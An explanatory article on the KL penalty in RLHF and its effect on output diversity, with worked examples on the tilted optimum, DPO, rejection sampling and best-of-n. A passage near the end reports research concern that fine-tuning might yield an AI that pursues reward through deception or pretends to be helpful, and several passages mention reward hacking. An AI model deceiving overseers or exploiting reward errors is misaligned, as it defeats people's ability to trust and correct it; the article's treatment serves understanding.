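# The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the loss of output diversity

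## Language models as distributions, and the KL penalty in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Models trained this way tend to give less varied answers than they did before. The KL penalty is the usual protection against this loss of variety, but some researchers think it is also one of the causes.

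### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The product of these probabilities along a response y to a prompt x is the probability of the whole response:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_n | x, y_1 … y_{n−1})

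Every possible response therefore has a probability, usually a tiny one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In some experiments it wrote continuations of 24 tokens, so its distribution covered more than 10^112 strings. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so a second run on the same prompt may give a different answer. How much the answers vary depends on the distribution, and training reduces variety by moving probability from many responses onto a few.

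Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and the model answers "red" with probability 0.5, "blue" with 0.3 and "green" with 0.2. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y)

The colour distribution has an entropy of 1.03 nats, the nat being the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Three equally likely colours would give 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers, and a model that always answered "red" would have an entropy of zero.

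Sampling temperature changes the spread of the distribution without retraining. The network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts these scores to probabilities. A temperature T divides all logits by T before the conversion. For answers one token long, this is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 the three colours have probabilities 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and the entropy falls to 0.85 nats. At T = 2 the probabilities are 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263, and the entropy rises to 1.08 nats. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one.

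### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, developers produce a base model by adjusting the network to raise the probability it gives to each next token in a very large body of text. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that this objective rewards imitation of whatever the text contains, including insults and falsehoods. A base model also has no particular tendency to do what a user asks.

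The later stages address this. The best-known account of them is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the contractors wrote example answers and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The team made sixteen passes over these data because longer training raised the human ratings, although the model had begun to overfit by the usual measure after one pass. The SFT model then served as the reference model, π_ref, from which the KL penalty measures distance, so any variety that SFT had removed was also missing from the reference.

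Next came the preferences. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and every ranking breaks down into pairs; nine responses yield 36 of them. The team fitted a reward model r(x, y), a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. The link between that number and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians proposed in 1952:

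P(annotator prefers y_1 to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the annotator picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l is the other. This loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards so that the contractors' own demonstrations had a mean score of zero.

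The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people's choices reflect a single scale of quality and that their disagreements are noise. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and the formula cannot distinguish a careless annotator from one with different taste. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) traces the use of the formula in this setting to Christiano et al. (2017), who trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games.

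In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy π, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It answers prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each answer. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of the others, in small steps.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step from this pipeline. DPO trains the policy on the preference pairs with a simple cross-entropy loss, derived from the exact solution of the penalised objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint therefore remains implicit through the reference model.

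Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct, for example by running tests on code. Developers use it mainly in mathematics and programming, where such checks exist. They may keep the KL penalty or leave it out.

### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions p and q over the same answers,

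KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over samples from p, of the log of the ratio between the sample's probability under p and its probability under q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, so swapping p and q generally changes its value. This asymmetry matters a good deal for the diversity of answers.

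Take the colour distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the reference model, and let training produce the policy (0.70, 0.29, 0.01), which has nearly given up "green". The reverse KL, the direction that RLHF normally penalises, averages over the policy's own samples:

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.70·log(0.70/0.5) + 0.29·log(0.29/0.3) + 0.01·log(0.01/0.2) = 0.236 − 0.010 − 0.030 = 0.196 nats

The forward KL averages over the reference model's samples:

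KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.70) + 0.3·log(0.3/0.29) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.01) = −0.168 + 0.010 + 0.599 = 0.441 nats

If the policy's probability of "green" falls further, from 0.01 to 0.0001, and "blue" gains the difference, the reverse KL rises only from 0.196 to 0.235, while the forward KL triples to 1.35. If the probability of "green" falls to zero, the reverse KL is 0.236 and the forward KL is infinite. The reverse KL is an average over the policy's own samples, which no longer include "green", so it reflects only the extra probability on the other colours.

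Pretraining and SFT use the forward KL, with the training text in place of the reference model. Chaudhari and colleagues show that raising the probability of the text is the same as minimising the forward KL from the text's distribution to the model. The model incurs a large loss when it assigns almost no probability to something in the data, so it learns to spread its probability widely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a defect, because the model must also keep probability on the poor examples among the human demonstrations. RLHF uses the reverse KL, which penalises the model much less for leaving out answers.

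### The penalised objective

Reinforcement learning in RLHF seeks the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The expectation runs over the prompts and over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β sets how much reward one nat of divergence costs.

The formula concerns whole responses, although the model chooses one token at a time. The two views agree because the probability of a response is a product and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

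log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})]

The left side, averaged over the policy's responses, is the reverse KL. A program can therefore run both models over a sampled response, take the difference of their log-probabilities at each token, and subtract β times that difference from the reward for that token, while the reward model scores only the complete response. The difference is negative wherever the reference model gives the token a higher probability than the policy does, but the average over the policy's responses cannot be negative. Implementations differ in how they estimate this average from samples.

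Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses, and they set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At β = 0.1, a policy that moves 10 nats away from the reference must gain one standard deviation of reward to offset the penalty. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, so in other experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a target of 10 nats for cheerful continuations of a story and 6 for vividly descriptive ones. At 10 nats, the policy makes its typical response some 22,000 times as likely as the reference does, which over 24 tokens is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

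### What the penalty was for

The penalty came into sequence generation from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues reward while staying close to a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to small recurrent networks that composed melodies and proposed drug-like molecules. The network trained on existing melodies produced tunes that lacked direction, so they added rewards for following rules of music theory and penalised divergence from the original network. They explicitly aimed for diverse samples.

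They also compared two ways of staying close to the original. The simpler one adds the original network's log-probability to the reward. Its best policy is deterministic and always takes the single most valuable next note. Penalising the KL divergence subtracts the policy's own log-probability as well, and the best policy becomes random again. The reason is visible when the divergence is split in two:

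KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) − E[log π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π

Lowering the divergence means raising the policy's entropy, which encourages variety, but it also means choosing responses that already have high probability under the reference model.

Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with human preferences and large pretrained language models. They gave three reasons for using it. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. It was also part of the story continuation task, because they asked annotators to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and relevant to the story.

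A model trained without the KL penalty continued one excerpt from a novel with the same string of broken phrases, ending in "easily easily easily", in both printed samples. With an ordinary entropy bonus instead of the penalty, the two continuations differed somewhat but were still gibberish. A handful of samples cannot measure diversity, but these suggest that entropy alone was not enough and that the pull toward the reference model kept the text fluent. Similarly, when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty pulling toward natural language, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which annotators had been told to rate very low.

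Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, kept two of the reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", and it stops the policy from producing summaries unlike those the reward model was trained on. They had direct evidence for the second reason. When they optimised against an earlier reward model at a range of values of β, annotators judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Their main results don't test the first reason, because they sampled at temperature zero in the final human evaluations, so each model produced only one summary per post.

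In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues gave only one purpose for the penalty, which was to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. They found that RLHF lowered performance on several public benchmarks despite the penalty, so limiting KL divergence evidently did not preserve everything the earlier model could do. They countered most of the loss by adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives two purposes, preventing reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward, and maintaining linguistic competence. Unlike earlier accounts, neither paper lists preserving variety as a purpose.

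In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that maximising reward alone leads to distribution collapse, where the policy produces only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimal policy is instead the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by β. They think this explains why RLHF can maintain "the fluency and diversity" of the original model. The early experiments strongly support the claim about fluency, but the evidence they provide for diversity is limited to a few samples and an argument about entropy. The reverse KL penalty for dropping an answer entirely is also bounded, so these experiments leave open whether the penalty preserves the reference model's variety.

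## The distribution that the penalised objective aims at

The reverse KL penalty for dropping an answer is bounded, so it isn't obvious from the objective how much variety a policy should keep. But the objective has an exact solution, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A to D. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their rewards are 1, 1, 1.5 and 0. A and B are equally good, C is the best but fairly rare, and D is rare and bad. The entropy of the reference distribution is 1.14 nats.

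### Maximising reward alone

Without the penalty, a policy's score is its expected reward, Σ π(y)·r(y). This is a weighted average of the four rewards, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, 1.5, and it reaches 1.5 only if the policy always answers C. This optimal policy has zero entropy and does not depend on the reference probabilities. If A and B also had rewards of 1.5, every distribution over A, B and C would be optimal, including one that always answers A, so the objective would allow variety without favouring it.

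Korbak and colleagues distinguish this distribution collapse from two more familiar problems. One is poor exploration, where a policy that learns from its own samples never finds better answers. Sampling uniformly from all possible strings would fix that, but the best policy would still put all its probability on the top-scoring string. The other is a faulty reward. They argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and C were the best answer, nobody would want a model that could produce only C. They attribute the collapse to treating a language model only as a policy, which has to choose the best action, when it is also a generative model, which has to produce a range of samples.

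They cite reports of such degeneration in translation, summarisation, story generation, code generation and several other tasks, where the trained models became less fluent and less varied. These reports are weaker evidence than the argument itself, because the loss of fluency suggests that errors in the reward also contributed. A perfect reward would not give its highest score to clumsy text.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even when a person wants only the best translation or summary, because it measures the model's uncertainty, which matters where mistakes are costly. They add that a model's most probable output is often poor, and that methods which use the whole distribution do better, such as self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and compares their answers. This second argument is less convincing, because a collapsed policy would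 return the output with the highest reward, which need not be the most probable output of the original model.

### Deriving the optimum with the penalty

The appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* derives the best policy under the penalised objective in a few lines. The derivation assumes a policy that can take any form. Such a policy can choose its distribution for each prompt separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The quantity to maximise is

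J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Taking the factor −β out of both sums gives

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms in the bracket combine into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))]

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators do not add up to one. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, the tilted distribution π*:

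Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each denominator equals Z·π*(y). Substituting this and moving log Z out of the sum, which is possible because the policy's probabilities add up to one, gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z depends on the prompt, the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only the second term. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. (The inequality follows from log u ≤ u − 1, since −KL(π‖π*) = Σ π·log(π*/π) ≤ Σ (π* − π) ≤ 0.) The tilted distribution is therefore the only optimum, and its score is β·log Z.

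In the example with β = 1, the products π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)) are 1.359, 0.815, 0.672 and 0.050. They add up to Z = 2.897, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.469, 0.282, 0.232 and 0.017. This distribution scores log 2.897 = 1.064. The reference model scores 1.025, its average reward, because its penalty is zero. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 1.5 and a penalty of log(1/0.15) = 1.897, so it scores −0.397.

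The objective as first written penalises the reverse KL from the reference model, and its rewritten form penalises the reverse KL from π*. The reverse KL is minimised at the target, just as the forward KL is, so the direction does not make the optimum narrower, even though the reverse KL is often described as mode-seeking, meaning that it favours concentration on part of a target. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a similar result for a simple model whose outputs form two bell-shaped clusters, one for old behaviour and one for new. When the target contains both clusters, minimising the reverse KL recovers the target and keeps the old behaviour. The direction matters when the network cannot represent the target or when training stops before reaching it.

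### How β changes the four answers

The table shows the optimum for three values of β.

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.14 |
| β = 1 | 0.469 | 0.282 | 0.232 | 0.017 | 1.12 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.262 | 0.157 | 0.581 | 0.0005 | 0.96 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.00015 | 0.00009 | 0.99976 | below 10^−13 | 0.002 |

Whether the KL penalty preserves diversity depends on how large β is compared with the differences in reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes the penalty as maintaining diversity and preventing mode collapse to single high-reward answers. The formula supports this in a strict sense, because at any β above zero every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. But at β = 0.05 a user would have to sample about 4,000 times to expect one answer other than C, which in practice is collapse.

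A and B lose almost all their probability as β falls, but they stay in the ratio 5:3 in every row. Z cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves

π*(y_1)/π*(y_2) = [π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2)] · exp((r(y_1) − r(y_2))/β)

When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model. If SFT has made one of them rare relative to the other, it stays equally rare relative to the other at the optimum.

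The ratio also shows that π* depends on the rewards only through their differences divided by β. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves π* unchanged, and doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A published value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

As β grows, exp(r(y)/β) approaches 1 for every answer, and the optimum approaches the reference distribution. At β = 10 the four probabilities are already 0.499, 0.299, 0.157 and 0.045. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward answer. If several answers share the highest reward, the probability is split among them in proportion to their reference probabilities, whereas maximising reward with no penalty would allow any split. If C's reward were 1 instead of 1.5, the limit would be 0.526 for A, 0.316 for B and 0.158 for C.

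No finite reward can make the tilted distribution include an answer that the reference model never gives. A fifth answer, E, with a reference probability of zero would have a tilted probability of zero times an exponential, which is zero for any finite reward. A policy that gave E any probability would have an infinite reverse KL, and so an infinite penalty. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan make the same point about OAPL, a training method whose target is a tilted version of a frozen reference model. That target can preserve or reweight the kinds of output already present in the reference, but it cannot add new ones.

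Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is a matter of degree. An answer that the reference model gives 10^10 times less often than another needs a reward higher by β·log(10^10), or about 23β, to become equally likely.

Tilting doesn't always reduce variety. In the example, entropy falls at β = 1 mainly because D, which was already rare, has the lowest reward. If D's reward were 1, like those of A and B, entropy would rise from 1.14 to 1.19 nats at β = 1 and to 1.20 at β = 0.5, because C would take probability from the more common answers A and B. Entropy would then fall to 1.05 at β = 0.25, as C began to dominate. Some rewards make the optimum uniform. With β = 1 and rewards of 0, 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30 for A to D, each answer has a probability of one quarter, and entropy reaches its maximum of 1.39 nats.

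When β is large, the reward tilts the reference model only slightly. Entropy then rises if reward and log-probability are negatively correlated under the reference model, and falls if they are positively correlated. A slight tilt therefore makes answers more varied if the reward favours unusual ones, and less varied if it favours typical ones. Whether diversity is lost depends on which answers the annotators and the reward model prefer, and not on the form of the objective alone.

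### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to sum to one. The tilted distribution has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood. To make this exact, Korbak and colleagues introduce a true-or-false variable for whether the model is optimal. When β = 1, this variable is true with probability exp(r(y)) given a response y. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

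Subtracting 1.5 from each of the four rewards in the example makes them admissible and does not change the optimum. The likelihoods at β = 1 are then 0.61, 0.61, 1 and 0.22. Multiplying each by its reference probability and dividing by the total, 0.646, gives the β = 1 row of the table again.

Under this reading, RLHF with a KL penalty is variational inference with a neural network as the approximation. Dividing the rewritten objective by β gives J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π‖π*), so J(π)/β is a lower bound on log Z, the log-probability of the evidence. Statisticians often cannot compute a posterior directly, and variational inference approximates it by raising a bound of this kind. Another option is to sample from the posterior and leave the language model unchanged. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) do this approximately in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, for models whose weights they cannot access. They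 train a separate, smaller network to predict future rewards and steer the sampling.

Korbak and colleagues base their claim about fluency and diversity on this reading, because the penalty changes the goal from finding one best string to approximating a whole distribution. As evidence, they note that reinforcement learning degenerates without a divergence term, whereas generative distributional control gives results comparable to RLHF. That method minimises a forward KL to a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward.

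The comparison is good evidence that having a target distribution matters, but it does not show that the target is diverse. A posterior can be very narrow when the evidence is strong. At β = 1, the evidence favours C over A by a factor of exp(0.5), about 1.65, and the prior still largely determines the result. At β = 0.05, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, which overwhelms the prior. So the Bayesian reading explains how diversity can survive, but only when β is large enough to keep the evidence weak.

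Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and acknowledge that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also take the reward model as given, including any errors. Their account does not explain why expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. The same relation holds between the optima for different values of β when the distributions are only slightly tilted, because the gain in reward is then proportional to 1/β and the divergence to 1/β². But Bai and colleagues observed successive stages of training, not optima for different values of β.

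One practical benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target from approximating it. A model can lack variety because its target is narrow or because training has failed to reach the target, and the two faults need different remedies. A developer can also choose a different target. If the only aim is to exclude certain responses, the target can give them a probability of zero and rescale the rest. Excluding D this way gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158, with no further concentration on C.

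Korbak's thesis extends the idea to a sequence of training stages, where the posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next, so the evidence accumulates. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum at β = 1, uses the result as the new reference model, and repeats the process with the same rewards. The exponentials multiply, so four rounds at β = 1 lead to the same distribution as one round at β = 0.25, and C ends up with a probability of 0.581. Each round moves the policy only a short distance from that round's reference model, but the four rounds together move it much further from the original.

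All of this describes the optimum, and a trained network may differ from it. Korbak says that RLHF implements conditioning "in the limit". He distinguishes this from the stronger claim that the models RLHF produces in practice still work as predictors of text, conditioned on something that earns a high reward. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call this stronger claim the RLHF conditioning hypothesis in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), and they consider it plausible but uncertain.

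They are concerned mainly with safety, because training might instead produce an agent that pursues reward, possibly by deception. A network trained to predict text must already contain some mechanism for predicting people who pursue goals, and fine-tuning could repurpose it to choose the model's own actions. They suggest that a KL penalty could make this less likely by forcing the model to remain capable of general prediction. Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward does not determine which condition the model has learned, because text by a helpful AI and text by an AI pretending to be helpful might earn the same reward. The formula for π* does not resolve this, since it specifies the probabilities of responses but not how a network computes them.

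### How DPO reaches the same optimum

The formula for π* is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids computing Z by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β·log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and the term β·log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

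P(annotator prefers y_1 to y_2) = σ(β·log[π*(y_1 | x)/π_ref(y_1 | x)] − β·log[π*(y_2 | x)/π_ref(y_2 | x)])

In the example with β = 1, the log-ratio is log(0.232/0.15) = 0.436 for C and log(0.469/0.5) = −0.064 for A. Their difference, 0.5, equals the difference in reward, so an annotator should prefer C to A in σ(0.5) = 62% of comparisons. At β = 0.25 the log-ratios differ by 2, and multiplying by β gives 0.5 again.

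The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy in training and fit it to the annotators' choices by maximum likelihood. This means minimising the average, over all pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, of

−log σ(β·log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β·log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

This is the loss used to fit a reward model, with β times the policy's log-ratio in place of the reward. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly. Without this weighting, training could cause the model to degenerate.

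*Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that writing the reward in this way loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same human choices and the same optimal policy. From each set of equivalent functions, DPO picks the one for which Z equals 1. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, there are enough comparisons to determine the rewards, and the network can represent π*, then DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with an accurate reward model. Changing from PPO to DPO at the same β therefore does not change the target's diversity.

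The policies that the two methods produce can still differ. In one experiment, *Direct Preference Optimization* compared several methods on writing positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Since π* gives the highest reward possible at its distance from the reference, the PPO policies must have fallen short of the optimum for their prompts.

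## How that distribution relates to temperature, rejection sampling and best-of-n

Korbak and colleagues note that it is also possible to sample from the tilted distribution at decoding time, without any training. This makes it easier to see how varied the target distribution is, because there are no training errors to account for.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling. A program draws a response y from the reference model, computes its reward, and accepts it with probability

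exp((r(y) − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest reward that any response can earn. If it rejects the response, it draws again. The chance that one attempt both produces y and accepts it is π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). This is proportional to the tilted probability of y, so the accepted responses follow the tilted distribution exactly.

In the example with answers A to D, the program at β = 1 always accepts C, accepts A or B 61% of the time and accepts D 22% of the time. It needs an average of 1.5 draws per accepted answer. At β = 0.25 it needs 3.9 draws, and at β = 0.05 it needs 6.7. Lowering β further does not raise this average, because the reference model produces C in 15% of draws and the program accepts C at every β.

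With a real language model, the best response may be extremely rare, so the number of draws needed can keep rising as β falls. If a typical response earns 3 less than the best one, rejection sampling accepts it 5% of the time at β = 1 but only about once in 10^13 draws at β = 0.1. The average number of draws is exp(r_max/β)/Z, and the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the reference is the tilted distribution's average reward divided by β, minus log Z. Since the average reward cannot exceed r_max, the average number of draws is at least exp(KL). A target 10 nats from the reference, the distance that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful story continuations, would take an average of at least 22,000 draws per response.

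In practice, nobody knows r_max either. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) estimated the acceptance probabilities from 64 responses per prompt, kept 8 of them at β = 0.5, and used these to build preference pairs for training. As β grows, their method accepts every response, and as β approaches zero, it keeps only those with the highest rewards. They recommend a small β only where the reward model is accurate.

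The name "rejection sampling" can mislead. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF developers use it for a different procedure, in which they filter responses with a reward model and then fine-tune on the best ones. In Liu and colleagues' terms, this procedure is the limit as β approaches zero, so it lacks the protection for variety that a larger β gives.

A variant replaces the gradual acceptance probability with a threshold, and the program keeps drawing until a response's reward reaches it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this rewind-and-repeat. It samples from the kind of target that only excludes unacceptable responses. If a fraction w of the reference model's responses pass, the program needs 1/w draws on average and the KL divergence is log(1/w). In the example, a threshold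 of 1 excludes only D, and the divergence is 0.05 nats.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has a fixed cost. A program draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw has a reward no higher than that of y, and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The winner's reward is no higher than r(y) only if this holds for all n draws, which has probability F(y)^n. Beirami and colleagues therefore obtain, when all rewards differ,

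π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

In the example, best-of-n returns C if at least one of the n draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.85^n. This is 0.478 for n = 4 and 0.926 for n = 16. A and B have equal rewards, and if the program breaks ties by keeping whichever it drew first, their probabilities stay in the ratio 5:3.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, not their size, which can reduce variety. If C's reward were 1.001 instead of 1.5, C would be only trivially better than A and B, but best-of-16 would still return it 93% of the time. The tilted distribution at β = 1 would give C a probability of 0.155, barely more than the reference model does. But best-of-n can never make a response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model, because the response has to appear among the n draws. If the reference model spreads its probability over millions of responses, best-of-16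 still spreads its output over a great many of them.

The literature commonly gives the divergence of best-of-n from the reference as

KL(π_n‖π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. If no two draws have the same reward, each response can be ranked by u, the fraction of the reference distribution that it beats. For a single draw from the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the density of u is n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the best-of-n distribution to the reference. The divergence is the average of the log of this ratio, log n + (n − 1)·log u, over best-of-n responses. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, which gives the formula.

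A language model can give the same answer more than once in n samples, however, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n approaches always giving the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. In the example with answers A to D, the true divergence at n = 16 is 1.51 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

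The formula is accurate when every response is so unlikely that n draws rarely contain a duplicate. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is inaccurate for prompts with an obvious answer. Beirami and colleagues found a large gap between the formula and the true value at n of about 20 when they gave Gemma 9B the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Published curves that plot reward against this formula therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

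### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade

The table compares best-of-4 in the example with the tilted distribution at the same KL divergence, which has the highest average reward possible there.

| | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.326 | 0.196 | 0.478 | 0.000006 | 0.331 | 1.2390 |
| Tilted, β = 0.31 | 0.323 | 0.194 | 0.481 | 0.0013 | 0.331 | 1.2394 |

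Best-of-4 achieves almost all of the attainable reward. It differs mainly in D, which it practically eliminates. Beirami and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with three answers. The two methods produced visibly different distributions, but their curves of win rate (the probability that a response beats one from the reference model) against divergence nearly coincided. Best-of-n achieved a higher win rate than rewind-and-repeat at a given divergence, although rewind-and-repeat raises reward more for the same computation.

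Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, offer a theoretical reason why best-of-n comes close to the tilted distribution. They prove that if a method stays within the allowed divergence and its average reward is within ε of the optimum, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. A method with near-optimal reward is therefore close to the tilted distribution, though the guarantee weakens as β falls. They also show that best-of-n approaches the optimal reward as responses get longer, if n is the exponential of the allowed divergence. This second proof assumes that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens. In a numerical check with a three-token vocabulary and ten-token responses, best-of-3 already used the tokens in nearly the optimal proportions.

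In real text, each token depends on the tokens before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to sequences in which each step depends on a limited amount of recent context and the reward is a sum over adjacent steps. Many rewards do not have this form, since one false statement can spoil an otherwise good answer. The extended result also concerns the divergence per token, and a gap that vanishes per token can still be considerable over a whole response. It also requires n to grow exponentially with length.

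For a single draw, the best-of-n distribution equals the KL-regularized optimum if and only if the amount by which the reference model's rewards fall short of the maximum is exponentially distributed with mean β(n − 1). No finite set of answers meets this condition exactly, but in a discrete version with d equally likely answers, the difference between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

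Soft best-of-n modifies best-of-n to bring it closer to the tilted distribution for any reward. It picks one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always returning the highest-reward response. Two responses in the same batch with equal rewards are therefore equally likely to be picked, and one with a slightly higher reward is only slightly more likely. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) cites a proof by Verdun and colleagues that the remaining divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

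These results help explain why best-of-n often matches or beats reinforcement learning in experiments that plot reward against divergence. Best-of-n comes close to the optimal curve without any training, while a trained policy can fall well short of it, as PPO did in the film review experiment.

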